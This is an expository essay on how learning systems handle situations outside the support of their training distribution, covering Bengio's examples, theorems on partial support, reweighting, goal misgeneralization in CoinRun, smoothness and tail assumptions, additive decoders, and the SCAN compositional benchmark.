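# Generalising to situations that have zero probability in training

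## What it means for a situation to have zero probability in training

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and people usually judge them by testing them on new ones. The standard theory of why systems succeed on new examples assumes that these come from the same source as the old ones. For instance, a program that learned to recognise cats from a million photographs might be tested on the same sort of photograph of a different cat. Some situations break this assumption because the source never produces them. Unlike rare situations, they would not appear in the training examples however many were collected.

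People do meet such situations, and they usually cope. A reader can follow the plot of a science-fiction story in which the laws of physics differ from ours, and guess the ending. A driver who has only driven in one country can hire a car in another, with different traffic rules, and reach the hotel safely.

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). In *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Bengio (2019) argued that people can recombine concepts they already have even when the new combination has zero probability under the training distribution. His examples were science-fiction scenarios and escaping from a car by smashing the window with a headrest. Three days later, in a workshop talk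 called *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning*, Bengio (2019) repeated the point but replaced the headrest example with driving in an unknown city. In both talks he said that deep learning at the time was "not very successful" at this. In *Deep Learning 2.0*, an online lecture, Bengio (2020) used countries instead of cities, and called the country in which someone learned to drive a "latent variable" that can change.

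In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) offer a test: a situation has zero probability in training if it would be missing even from an infinite amount of data drawn from the training distribution. They argue that a science-fiction scenario easily meets this test, since it could be impossible in the reader's life or "even in the aggregate experiences of billions of humans living today". They also describe a driver who faces unfamiliar traffic rules, mainly to illustrate how a new situation demands conscious attention.

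### The training distribution and its support

Whether a situation has zero probability in training depends on the *training distribution*, the probability distribution that generates a learner's experience, rather than on the *sample*, the finite set of examples the learner happened to get. If someone has driven in France for ten years, her sample is the drives she made. The training distribution also covers drives she could easily have made but didn't, such as one with hail on the motorway or a cow on the slip road. The *support* of the distribution is the set of possible cases to which it gives positive probability. It includes the drive with the cow, but not a drive through a town where all the traffic keeps left.

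A learner that keeps collecting training data will almost surely meet a rare kind of case, but it will never meet a *zero-probability case*, which is a kind of situation outside the support of the training distribution. If a kind of case turns up with probability p on each independent draw, n draws miss it entirely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million case, a million draws miss it about 37% of the time, and ten million draws miss it about 0.005% of the time. If p is exactly zero, the probability of missing it is 1, however large n is.

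The words "kind of situation" matter in that definition because an exact situation can have probability zero and still occur. Speed, for example, is continuous, and under a continuous distribution every exact value has probability zero. The probability that a driver is travelling at exactly 50 km/h ten minutes after setting off is therefore zero, yet she must be travelling at some exact speed. Zero probability is informative about a range of speeds, such as 49 to 51 km/h, but not about a single speed. Even the set of all drives in which the speed at the ten-minute mark is exactly 50 km/h has probability zero, although it lies in the middle of the support, with familiar cases on every side. A case is outside the support in the sense needed here only if the training distribution puts no probability within some margin around it.

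Whether a situation has zero probability therefore depends on how one groups situations. This makes the unknown city a weaker example than the foreign country. Its streets are new in every detail, but an experienced driver has driven in unfamiliar cities many times. If the traffic there obeys the rules she knows, the situation is arguably still inside the support.

A case is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution, even if the two have the same support. For example, a driver who moves from a dry region to a rainy one faces a different distribution because wet roads, which were always possible, are now common. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) uses the term more narrowly, for training and test distributions with disjoint supports, which makes every OOD case a zero-probability case. The broader sense is more useful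 because it lets us distinguish cases that had zero probability in training from cases that were only less common.

A test is *zero-shot* if the learner gets no examples of the new kind of case before it has to perform. Goyal and Bengio treat this as one extreme of a scale on which a learner may get k examples of the new distribution. Our driver is in a zero-shot position as she leaves the airport car park. Twenty minutes later she has seen examples of left-hand traffic, so her position is no longer zero-shot, even though such traffic still has zero probability under her training distribution.

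### Three different zeros

Researchers use "zero probability" in at least three senses, and a situation can have zero probability in one sense but not in the others.

A situation may have zero probability in training only because it is missing from the sample. This is common in language, since most good sentences have never been written down. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), a study of how people and language models treat impossible events, computed one set of word probabilities from raw counts over 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even in a sample that large, a sequence can have a count of zero, so the study added 0.1 to every count, in effect assuming that the sequence was absent by chance. If a context occurs N times and a token never follows it, the token then gets a small but positive probability of 0.1/(N + 0.1V), where V is the size of the vocabulary.

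A situation may lie outside the support of the training distribution, so that the process generating the data has zero probability of producing it. The sample alone can't establish this, because a count of zero is consistent with a true probability of either zero or one in a hundred trillion. In practice, people base the claim on what they know about how the data was produced. For example, if a fleet of cars recorded video only on French roads, its owners can be confident that left-hand traffic is outside the support, because they know where the cars were.

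Or the learner's own model may rule the case out. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how likely language models are to reproduce passages of books word for word. They multiplied the probabilities of the successive tokens, so that 50 tokens at 90% each give a passage about 0.5%. In their main experiments the model could pick each token only from its 40 likeliest candidates. A passage with even one token outside those forty gets exactly 0%, and the model will never produce it however often one asks. A sentence can therefore stand in the training text and still get a zero from the model. (The network itself gives every token some positive probability. The cut-off makes the zero.)

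If a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule itself assigns zero probability to a hypothesis, no evidence can raise that probability. The rule multiplies the hypothesis's old probability by how well it predicts the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. For example, a driver who gave zero probability to a country driving on the left would have to keep finding other explanations for the oncoming cars.

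Bengio, then, credits people with a model of the world that gives some probability to situations that have none under the training distribution, as the driver's model does for the foreign town. Data alone cannot tell a learner what to expect in such situations, so the learner has to rely on assumptions.

### Four kinds of case

Cases outside the support differ in what exactly is new about them.

The mildest kind of zero-probability situation is a new combination of known parts. In Li's example, a model that has learned from blue rectangles and green triangles must recognise a blue triangle. Blue and triangles both have positive probability in training, but they never occur together. Handling such cases is called *compositional generalisation*, or systematic generalisation in many papers. The headrest and the car window are another example.

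A case may also be new because a *hidden variable* has taken a new value. A hidden variable is an unobserved condition that shapes what the learner observes, and for the driver it is the country. Write P(left) for the probability of meeting traffic that keeps left. Over all the countries c in which a person might have learned,

P(left) = Σ P(c) · P(left | c),

and this is comfortably above zero, because some countries drive on the left. For someone whose experience all comes from France, only the term P(left | France) counts, and it is zero. Whether the case has zero probability depends on whether the training distribution means "driving" or "driving as this person came to know it". Bengio's example needs the second reading.

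In another kind of zero-probability situation, the laws themselves change. In causal models, a *mechanism* is a stable rule by which some variables determine another, as gravity determines how a dropped ball moves. A story in which gravity repels changes one such rule. The characters still want things, wood still burns, and a reader can work out that soup would rise out of an uncovered bowl. Goyal and Bengio make the same distinction between changing the value of an unobserved variable and changing a mechanism.

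The hardest cases contain a new element that the learner cannot assemble from what it already has. Riding a bicycle for the first time is an example, since no description of balance is enough to teach it. Goyal and Bengio note that people may need only a single example or definition to learn a concept they can define in terms of older ones, but take much longer to learn a new skill or an entirely new category of object. It is doubtful that any human or machine can handle such a skill or category zero-shot.

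The borders between these kinds are not sharp, and they depend on how the learner represents the world. If the driver who lands in Britain already thinks of the side of the road as something that varies by country, she is applying a familiar rule to a new input. If it has never occurred to her that the side could vary, then for her a rule of driving has changed. Goyal and Bengio observe that people coin new words when their existing ones cannot explain a change, and that such a word often names a new hidden variable, which makes the change easy to explain. So a person can move a case from one kind to another by thinking about it. In his 2019 slides, Bengio classes everything as new combinations, which fits the headrest well but the science-fiction story less well. A reader can combine "ball" with "falls upward", but what happens next in the story depends on the altered law.

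### Events and descriptions

All of this assumes that we know what counts as the learner's experience. For people, it could mean only the events they have lived through, which is what Goyal and Bengio count when they call a scenario impossible in the aggregate experience of humanity. It could also include every description they have met in books, films and conversation. Nobody has watched a person walk through a wall, but almost everybody has heard a ghost story in which it happens, so it has zero probability under the first definition but not under the second.

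A language model learns from text, so its training distribution is made of the descriptions, and these include plenty of fiction about impossible things. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, short passages from 571 works of fiction with one character's name blanked out and no other names left in. The passages contain almost no clues to the missing name, and one of the researchers who tried to guess the names unaided got none right. GPT-4 named the character correctly in 23.5% of passages from science fiction and fantasy, against 3.3% for bestsellers and 2.9% for romance. Of the 20 in-copyright books it had memorised best, 12 were science fiction or fantasy. *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* had the highest score overall, at 98%.

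These scores measure memorisation, which tends to increase with the number of copies of a text on the web. They show that the training text included stories of this kind, but not what share of it was fantasy. Later work by Cooper and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They found that Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, had memorised the first Harry Potter book so thoroughly that it could regenerate nearly the whole text from the opening words. Most of the models they tested had not memorised most books, but for this model, flying broomsticks are far inside the support of the training distribution.

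Hu and colleagues provide a neat demonstration that the probability of an event and the probability of its description are different quantities. They wrote phrases such as "baking a cake inside a freezer", which is impossible, and "baking a cake inside a sigh", which they call inconceivable because it makes no sense in any world. Asked how likely the events were, on a scale from 0 to 100, 50 people gave the two categories average ratings of 5.0 and 4.2, a difference well within the noise. Yet a separate group of 149 had little trouble telling them apart. They labelled the inconceivable phrases "nonsense" 83% of the time, and the impossible ones "impossible" 63% of the time. Five neural language models also separated the categories, giving the inconceivable phrases lower probability on average. Among these phrases the models' probabilities varied widely, where people's ratings sat at the bottom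 of the scale. The people were rating events and the models were scoring strings of words, so there is no contradiction in this. (Word counts alone did not separate the two categories, so the models had learned something beyond which words occur together.)

Bengio's two examples are driving in Britain and continuing a story about magic. If a language model says which side of the road to use or continues the story sensibly, that is weak evidence that it can handle zero-probability cases, because its training text has many examples of both. But for a driving system that learned only from video of French roads, left-hand traffic is outside the support of the training data.

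People are somewhere in between. Most drivers who arrive in Britain have never driven on the left, but they have known since childhood that the British do, and have probably seen it in films. They already know the rule from these descriptions, and only acting on it is new. Goyal and Bengio emphasise this ability to take a new rule from a single sentence and apply it without practice, "albeit awkwardly and slowly at first".

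## Why training data cannot settle what lies outside its support

A learner can fit its training data perfectly and still behave badly outside the support. To see how badly, it helps to split its error on a test into two parts. Write S for the support of the training distribution, P_test(S) for the share of test cases inside S, and R for an error rate, the share of cases the learner gets wrong. Then

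R_test = P_test(S) · R_inside + P_test(not S) · R_outside.

Suppose a driving system trained on video of French roads makes no mistakes inside S, and 5% of its test drives take place in Britain. Its total error is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × R_outside, which could be anything from 0% to 5%. More French video does not narrow this range, since it can only reduce R_inside, which is already zero. The range is this small only because few of the test drives are in Britain. If the system were used only in London, its error could be anything from 0% to 100%.

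Both ends of the range are possible because different rules can fit the same data. "Keep right" and "keep to the side that other traffic keeps to" are equivalent on every French road. In Britain, a system that learned the first rule would get every drive wrong, while one that learned the second would make no mistakes. The rule a system learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the preference or assumption that makes a learner choose one rule over others that fit the same data. Testing the system on French drives held back from training wouldn't help, because that measures only R_inside.

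### Rare events and reweighting

Rare events are a milder problem than zero-probability ones because more data helps. If drivers meet a loose horse on the motorway once in a million drives, a dataset of ten million drives will include about ten such encounters, but it will still include no situations that have zero probability in training.

If horses are much more common in the test than in training, an engineer can apply a standard remedy called *reweighting*, even if only ten of ten million training drives include a horse. The engineer multiplies the error on each training example by p_test/p_train, the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. If 5% of test drives include a horse, each training drive with a horse counts 0.05/0.000001 = 50,000 times. The ten drives then make up 10 × 50,000/10,000,000 = 5% of the weighted total, the same share as in the test. An estimate based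 on ten drives is unreliable, but it improves as the data grows.

For the British drives, p_train is zero and the ratio is 0.05/0, which has no value. Nobody ever has to do this division, though, because the sample contains no British drive to multiply, so the failure is easy to miss. Averaged over the training distribution, the reweighted error is

Σ p_train(x) · [p_test(x)/p_train(x)] · error(x) = Σ p_test(x) · error(x) = P_test(S) · R_inside,

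where both sums run over the cases x in S. Reweighting therefore recovers the part of the test error that comes from inside the support and leaves out the rest. For the French system it would give an error of 0%, whatever happens in Britain. The only warning is that the weights average 0.95 instead of 1, so an engineer who knew both distributions exactly could tell that 5% of the test was missing.

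*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that reweighting methods assume that the support of the test distribution lies inside the training support. Outside the training support, the paper argues, the problem is ill-posed (more than one answer fits the data) unless one assumes something about how the test cases relate to the training cases.

### Two theorems about support

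*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems that make this precise. The setting is an infinite list of possible cases, each with a correct answer of yes or no. The learner knows that the rule giving these answers is one of a given collection of candidates. It trains on correctly labelled examples drawn independently from a distribution Q, and is then tested on cases from a distribution P.

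Theorem 17 covers *full support*, where Q gives every case positive probability. If the collection of rules is finite, some learner succeeds whichever rule is true, meaning that for any ε, δ > 0, some number of examples is enough to keep its error under P at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof starts from the fact that any two rules in the collection differ on at least one case, so Q gives positive probability to the set of cases where they differ. Let α be the smallest of these probabilities. With M rules, the chance that n examples miss at least one of these sets is at most M(M − 1)(1 − α)ⁿ. For ten rules and an α of one in a million, this bound is about 0.4% after ten million examples. Once the sample includes a case from every set, only the true rule fits all the examples. The learner then makes no errors under any P, even one in which the rare cases are common.

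Theorem 18 covers *partial support*. It assumes at least three candidate rules and a test distribution with full support. Under these assumptions, there is a training distribution Q, with infinitely many cases in its support, and a fixed ε above zero such that every learner, at every sample size, has an error above ε with probability at least one half for at least one candidate rule.

This follows from the fact that each case has only two possible answers, so on any given case at least two of three rules agree. With infinitely many cases and only three pairs of rules, some pair must agree on infinitely many cases. Let Q draw only from those. The learner then sees the same data whichever of the two rules is true, so it gives the same output. Wherever the rules differ, this output is wrong under one of them. If the cases on which they differ have a test probability of Δ, the learner's errors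 under the two rules add up to at least Δ, so at least one of the errors is Δ/2 or more. In the driving example Δ is 5%, so no system trained only on French roads can guarantee an error below 2.5% under both rules. (With only two candidate rules the theorem could fail, since they might differ on every case, and a single example would then settle which is true.)

Theorem 18 guarantees only that some harmful Q exists. A partial support does no harm if it includes cases where the candidate rules give different answers. For instance, if the French video included one private car park where traffic keeps left, "keep right" would no longer fit the data.

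Assumptions about the rule can also make up for missing cases. Yang and colleagues cite a result about finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states. If the true rule is an automaton with at most q states, the answers for all strings of up to 2q − 2 symbols determine the answers for every longer string. With ten states, all strings of up to 18 symbols are enough. But this result depends on splitting the cases by length. Yang and colleagues show that for any collection of more than two rules and any number of training cases, there is another split into training and test cases on which no learner succeeds under every rule.

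### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which two rules matched throughout a neural network's training but diverged outside it. The network learned to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The player starts at the left end of a level, has to dodge enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, which varied a great deal, but "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in all of them.

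The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and competently made its way to the end of the level. When they retrained agents with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for the coin, and a larger share helped further. Including these levels brings the moved coin inside the support, where the two rules earn different rewards.

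*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a later variation of the experiment, in which the training coins were spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level. In the test, the agent coped with coins anywhere, including the other 80%, where no training coin had been. This fits the point about Theorem 18, that the support needs to include cases that distinguish the rules but not every test case. The training data would also have fitted an odder rule, such as "get the coin if it is near the end, and otherwise ignore it", so the network's inductive bias must have ruled that out.

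In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Players often run into the coin by accident. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava, and reports that it kept moving to the right after it passed the coin. So a score on zero-probability cases means little unless we know what a learner would score by following the wrong rule.

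In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. A neural network may therefore need many counterexamples to discard a rule that the learner in Theorem 17 would discard after one. In a further experiment, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from its inductive bias.

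### Prior probabilities at zero and near zero

In a learner that uses Bayes' rule, much of the inductive bias is explicit, because each hypothesis starts with a *prior*, its probability before any data. For two hypotheses A and B,

odds after the data = odds before × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

Suppose a driver who has only ever been in France considers two hypotheses: that some countries drive on the left, and that every country drives on the right. Both predict the same traffic in France, so each drive there multiplies the odds between them by 1, and after ten years the odds are unchanged. The same is true of any two rules that agree throughout the support, so what a Bayesian learner expects outside the support comes from its prior.

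New evidence can quickly raise a very low probability, as long as the prior is not zero. Suppose a driver arrives in an unfamiliar country and gives "traffic here keeps left" a prior probability of one in a million. Suppose also that 99% of cars are on the left if that is the local rule, and 1% are if it isn't, perhaps because they are overtaking. Each car she sees on the left then multiplies the odds by 99, assuming the cars are independent. After three such cars the odds are about even, and after four they are about 96 to 1 in favour of left-hand traffic. If her prior were zero, the odds would stay at zero however many cars she saw.

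A learner can therefore recover when a situation had zero probability in training, but not when its prior for the correct hypothesis is zero. However, a small prior helps only after the driver has seen some left-hand traffic, which a zero-shot test does not allow. A learner also cannot give a positive prior to a hypothesis it cannot represent.

### The convex-hull objection

One might object that machine-learning systems routinely work outside their training data, so zero-probability cases are not special. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) give the best support for this in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They define interpolation as prediction at a point inside the *convex hull* of the training sample, the smallest convex region that contains it. For dots on a sheet of paper, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Prediction outside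 the hull is extrapolation, and they argue that in more than 100 dimensions almost all prediction is of this kind.

Balestriero and colleagues rely on a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 about N points spread uniformly at random over a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of those points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. Balestriero and colleagues also tested a million training images and 100,000 test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, describing each image by features from inside a trained network. With ten randomly chosen features, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but this dropped to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. Since networks classify such photographs well, Balestriero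 and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not predict how well a network will perform.

A new point can lie outside the convex hull of the training points and still be inside the support. In the theorem about the ball, the new point comes from the same uniform distribution as the training points, so it is always inside the support. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already explained why such a point can still be outside the hull: most of the volume in high dimensions lies near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius holds 99.4% of the volume, so a new point will usually lie outside the hull of a modest sample. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls computing the hull "ultimately useless" when there are more dimensions than samples, because a new point will almost never be inside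 it.

A point can also be inside the hull but outside the support. Suppose the training data contains drives from both France and Britain, and records each car's position across the road. The average of a French position and a British one is the middle of the road, which is inside the hull even though drivers in neither country drive there. So by the hull definition, a system may be extrapolating on an ordinary drive and interpolating on one that has zero probability in training. The error formula at the start depends only on S, so the argument about hulls doesn't affect it.

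Networks may still interpolate in a looser sense. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends an earlier formula that expresses a trained network's output on a new case as its initial output plus a weighted sum of contributions from the training examples. An example gets more weight if small changes to the network's parameters affect the outputs for that example and the new case in similar ways. Two images with very different pixels can be similar by this measure. But the formula doesn't guarantee that the contributions are correct for a new case, and Guo and colleagues link failures outside the training distribution to patterns that the measure cannot capture.

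### What smoothness and tail assumptions make possible

Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, calls the problem "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand". In his view, a useful assumption must hold at least approximately in real problems, and some algorithm must be able to do better even when it holds only approximately. Some researchers assume that effects add up, or that only a hidden variable has changed. For quantities that vary continuously, a natural assumption is that they vary smoothly.

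*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) reviews several methods of this kind. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the derivatives of a curve outside the support stay within the bounds they had inside it. For example, if the slope of a curve is always between 1 and 3 inside the support and its height at the edge is 10, then under this assumption its height is between 15 and 25 five units beyond the edge, and between 60 and 160 fifty units beyond. The range widens with distance, but the data alone would allow any height. The assumption can also be false. For instance, nobody could tell from measurements of how water flows between 10 °C and 90 °C that it freezes at 0 °C.

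Engression, a method by Shen and Meinshausen, assumes that random noise affects the input before the curve turns it into an output. Near the edge of the support, the noise pushes some inputs past the edge, so the outputs contain some information about the curve just beyond it.

Stronger smoothness assumptions allow extrapolation further from the training data. The usual bounds on error under a new distribution add the error on the training distribution to a measure of the distance between the two distributions. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, point out that more training data does not reduce this distance, so the bounds are informative only for small shifts. They instead study holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their exact values in a small region determine them throughout their domain. A finite sample never provides all these values exactly,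 and small errors can grow very fast outside the region. For instance, a polynomial of degree 20 can stay within 0.01 of zero from −1 to 1 and still reach about 36 at 1.1.

Adcock and colleagues work out when a model can still generalise outside its training support. They train on inputs between −1 and 1 in every variable and test on a larger box. If the function is smooth enough, the error keeps falling as the number of noise-free samples grows, even if every test case lies outside the training support. The smoothness required rises steeply with the size of the test box. For the error to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples, their condition requires about 18 times as much smoothness when the test box is twice as wide as the training box as when it is 10% wider. Many quantities in physics and engineering are smooth enough for this result to apply, but it does not cover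 conventions such as which side of the road people drive on.

Assumptions about tails concern values more extreme than any on record. Engelke and colleagues explain that, above a high threshold u, most well-known distributions come close to a standard form:

P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ).

σ sets the scale and γ determines how heavy the tail is. An engineer can estimate both from moderately large values and then calculate the probability of much larger ones. For a river with u = 100, σ = 20 and γ = 0.2, about 0.4% of the floods above 100 would exceed 300, even if no flood on record has come close to 300.

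This takes the engineer outside the sample but not outside the support. Engelke and colleagues assume that the training and test distributions are the same, so the floods they consider are rare but have nonzero probability. Such cases are still hard in practice. According to studies that Engelke and colleagues cite, AI weather models generalise less well to record-breaking events than physics-based models do.

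If γ is −0.2 instead of 0.2, the same formula implies that no flood can exceed 200, so a flood of 300 has zero probability. With 50 floods above the threshold, the standard error of an estimate near 0.2 is about 0.17, which is too large to rule out a negative value. The engineer may therefore be unable to tell from the data whether a flood of 300 is rare or impossible.

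## Recombining known parts into combinations that never occur

Smoothness assumptions help little when a new situation combines familiar parts. The simplest useful assumption in these cases is that the effects of the parts add up.

Suppose a café charges €2 for a coffee, €5 for a coffee with cake and €4 for a coffee with brandy, and nobody has ever ordered a coffee with both. Most people would expect to pay €7, because cake adds €3 and brandy adds €2. To put this in symbols, let a be 1 if the order includes cake and 0 if not, let b do the same for brandy, and let f(a, b) be the price. The guess assumes that

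f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b),

from which it follows that

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 5 + 4 − 2 = 7.

The three known prices don't determine g and h separately, since the €2 for the coffee itself could belong to either. This doesn't matter, because only their sum appears on the bill.

But the café might have a special price for cake and brandy together. To allow for this, we can add an *interaction term*, which depends on both parts at once:

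f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + c · a · b.

In every order so far, either a or b was zero, so c had no effect on the price. The new order costs 7 + c, which could be anything. The known prices also fit a rule in which the effects multiply, which would make the new order cost 5 × 4 / 2 = €10. As with the two rules for French roads, the data don't determine whether €7 or €10 is right.

If prices are additive and the café offers 20 optional extras, then 21 prices (a plain coffee, and a coffee with each extra alone) determine the prices of all 1,048,576 possible orders.

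However, it isn't enough for every part to appear somewhere in the data. Suppose we know only that a plain coffee costs €2 and a coffee with both extras costs €7. We have then seen orders with and without each extra, but a coffee with cake alone could still cost anything, because additivity implies only that the two missing prices sum to €9. To work out the missing prices, we need to be able to get from any known order to any other by changing one part at a time, passing only through known orders.

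### Pictures that add up

A learner that sees only pictures has to discover their parts before it can recombine them. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) shows when a learner can do both.

One of their examples uses pictures of two coloured balls. The positions of the balls are hidden variables, because the learner gets only the pixels. It trains an *encoder*, which turns each picture into a few numbers, and a *decoder*, which turns those numbers back into a picture. Its only goal is to recover the original picture. The decoder is *additive* if it adds up separate pictures, one for each ball:

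picture = picture₁(z₁) + picture₂(z₂),

where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers describing each ball, and the addition is done pixel by pixel.

Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each half of the learned decoder draws one ball and nothing else, apart from constants that cancel out in the sum. They assume that the true pictures are additive and change smoothly as the balls move, and that different positions produce different pictures. They also assume that the learner uses the right number of hidden variables and reconstructs the training pictures perfectly.

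The pictures must also depend on the balls' positions in a sufficiently nonlinear way. If every pixel were a linear function of the two heights, the learner could reconstruct the scene equally well from their sum and difference. Changing either number would then move both balls.

Finally, the training support must be connected, meaning that a continuous path within it joins any two training scenes. Otherwise, the learner's first number could stand for the red ball in one region of the support and the blue ball in another. A similar problem arose in the café example when only the prices of the plain coffee and the coffee with both extras were known.

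The *Cartesian-product extension* of the training support contains every scene in which each ball's position occurred in training, even if the two positions never occurred together. *Cartesian-product extrapolation* means generating all of these scenes correctly. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that the learned decoder does this under the assumptions above.

They tested this with two balls that moved only up and down, at heights from 0 to 1. In training, the balls were never both above 0.5, which removed a quarter of the possible scenes. An additive decoder could still draw both balls in the upper half of the picture, but a non-additive decoder could not. The researchers also measured how well each system recovered the true heights in these unseen scenes, using a score based on rank correlation with a maximum of 100. The additive system scored 89.5 and the other 73.7, averaged over ten training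 runs that varied a good deal. Both had reconstructed the training pictures almost perfectly, so the difference could not be seen in their training errors.

A learner can also find the right parts but combine them wrongly. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that separating the hidden variables within the training support doesn't guarantee correct images outside it. The decoder must also be restricted in how it combines the parts, and their theorem requires it to be additive.

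This restriction fails when one ball passes in front of the other. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0 when neither ball covers it, 5 when only the red ball does and 4 when only the blue ball does. If both balls cover it, an additive decoder gives it brightness 9. In a real picture the ball in front hides the other, so the brightness is 5 or 4. The interaction term is then −4 or −5, and pictures without overlap contain no information about it. Lachapelle and colleagues discarded all pictures with overlaps in their experiments with balls that moved in two dimensions.

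Treating both balls as a single part avoids the problem, because additivity doesn't restrict what happens within a part, but the Cartesian-product extension is then just the training support, so the theorem covers no new scenes. Many systems for separating objects use masks to assign each pixel to an object. These systems can represent overlaps, but they are not additive, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

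### Predicting interactions from one factor at a time

In medicine, researchers may know how each of two drugs works alone but not how they interact. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) proposes a way to predict some interactions from data in which only one factor is active at a time. Like engression, the method relies on noise in the input.

For example, suppose the response to doses x₁ and x₂ of two drugs is

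Y = 2^(x₁ + x₂ + ε),

where ε is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With no drug, the median response is 1, and about 16% of responses are above 2. With one unit of either drug, the median is 2, and about 16% of responses are above 4. So a unit of either drug does the same as an increase of one standard deviation in the noise. The unusually high responses to a single drug therefore reveal what a higher total dose would do, and the predicted median for one unit of each drug is 4. If the median effects simply added up, it would be 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

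This still depends on an assumption that the data cannot check. The rule

Y = 2^(x₁ + ε) + 2^(x₂ + ε) − 2^ε

gives exactly the same responses whenever one of the doses is zero, but its median for the combination is 3. Šola and colleagues exclude rules like this by requiring every interaction term to involve at least two factors. They also require the total interaction to increase strictly with the noise, and their main theorem restricts the curves to a family built from exponentials and polynomials. The neural networks they use in practice don't enforce all of these conditions.

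Their results on real data are mixed. In one collection of cancer-drug experiments, they trained on 11,856 measurements of single drugs and tested on 358,560 measurements of pairs. Their method had a mean squared error of 1.05, compared with 1.68 for an additive neural network and 2.52 for an ordinary one. These errors are measured relative to the variance of the training responses, so even the best method was typically off by about one standard deviation. In a larger collection, the additive network did better, with an error of 0.73 compared with 0.82 for theirs. A researcher who had only the single-drug measurements could not have known which method to trust in each collection.

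Šola and colleagues also tried to predict how well neural networks would perform when five training settings changed together, using only 39 results in which one setting changed at a time. Their method had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks, although on one of these it was practically tied with engression. On the eighth, its error was almost twice engression's. They suggest that the settings made so little difference in this task that there was little interaction to model.

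### Commands and questions

Rules of language can determine the meaning of a new sentence from its known parts, much as additivity determines a new sum from known numbers. If "x twice" always means doing x and then doing x again, anyone who knows this rule and the word "jump" can work out what "jump twice" means.

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni tested whether neural networks learn rules for recombining known parts. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs each of 20,910 commands, made from 13 words, with the correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means turning left and then jumping. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the leading method in machine translation. They tried 180 network designs and tested them on commands missing from training.

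| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which appeared only on its own in training | 90.3% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump", which appeared only on its own in training | 1.2% |

In the random split, the test commands were missing from training only by chance, so they were still inside the support in the sense used here. The networks did well on these commands, and one that trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the rest right. For the "jump" test, Lake and Baroni deliberately removed every combination containing that word from training, so a larger sample from the same source would not have included "jump twice".

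The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" apparently arose because the networks had to be trained on an action in different contexts before they could use it in new ones. Both commands appeared only on their own, but the *action* of turning left was common in training, because commands such as "walk left" also require it. The action of jumping occurred only in response to the single word "jump".

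The networks may have failed because nothing in the training data showed that "jump" belongs to the same category as "walk", which English speakers already know. To test this, Lake and Baroni added combinations with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% with eight added and 88.4% with 32. The extra examples helped, but a learner that had found the rule wouldn't have needed 32 of them to apply it to one more verb.

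A network can score well and still behave oddly. One network that did well on "turn left" correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". In the test with longer action sequences, stopping too early explained only some of the networks' errors. Even when the researchers supplied the correct number of actions, the best network got only 60.2% right.

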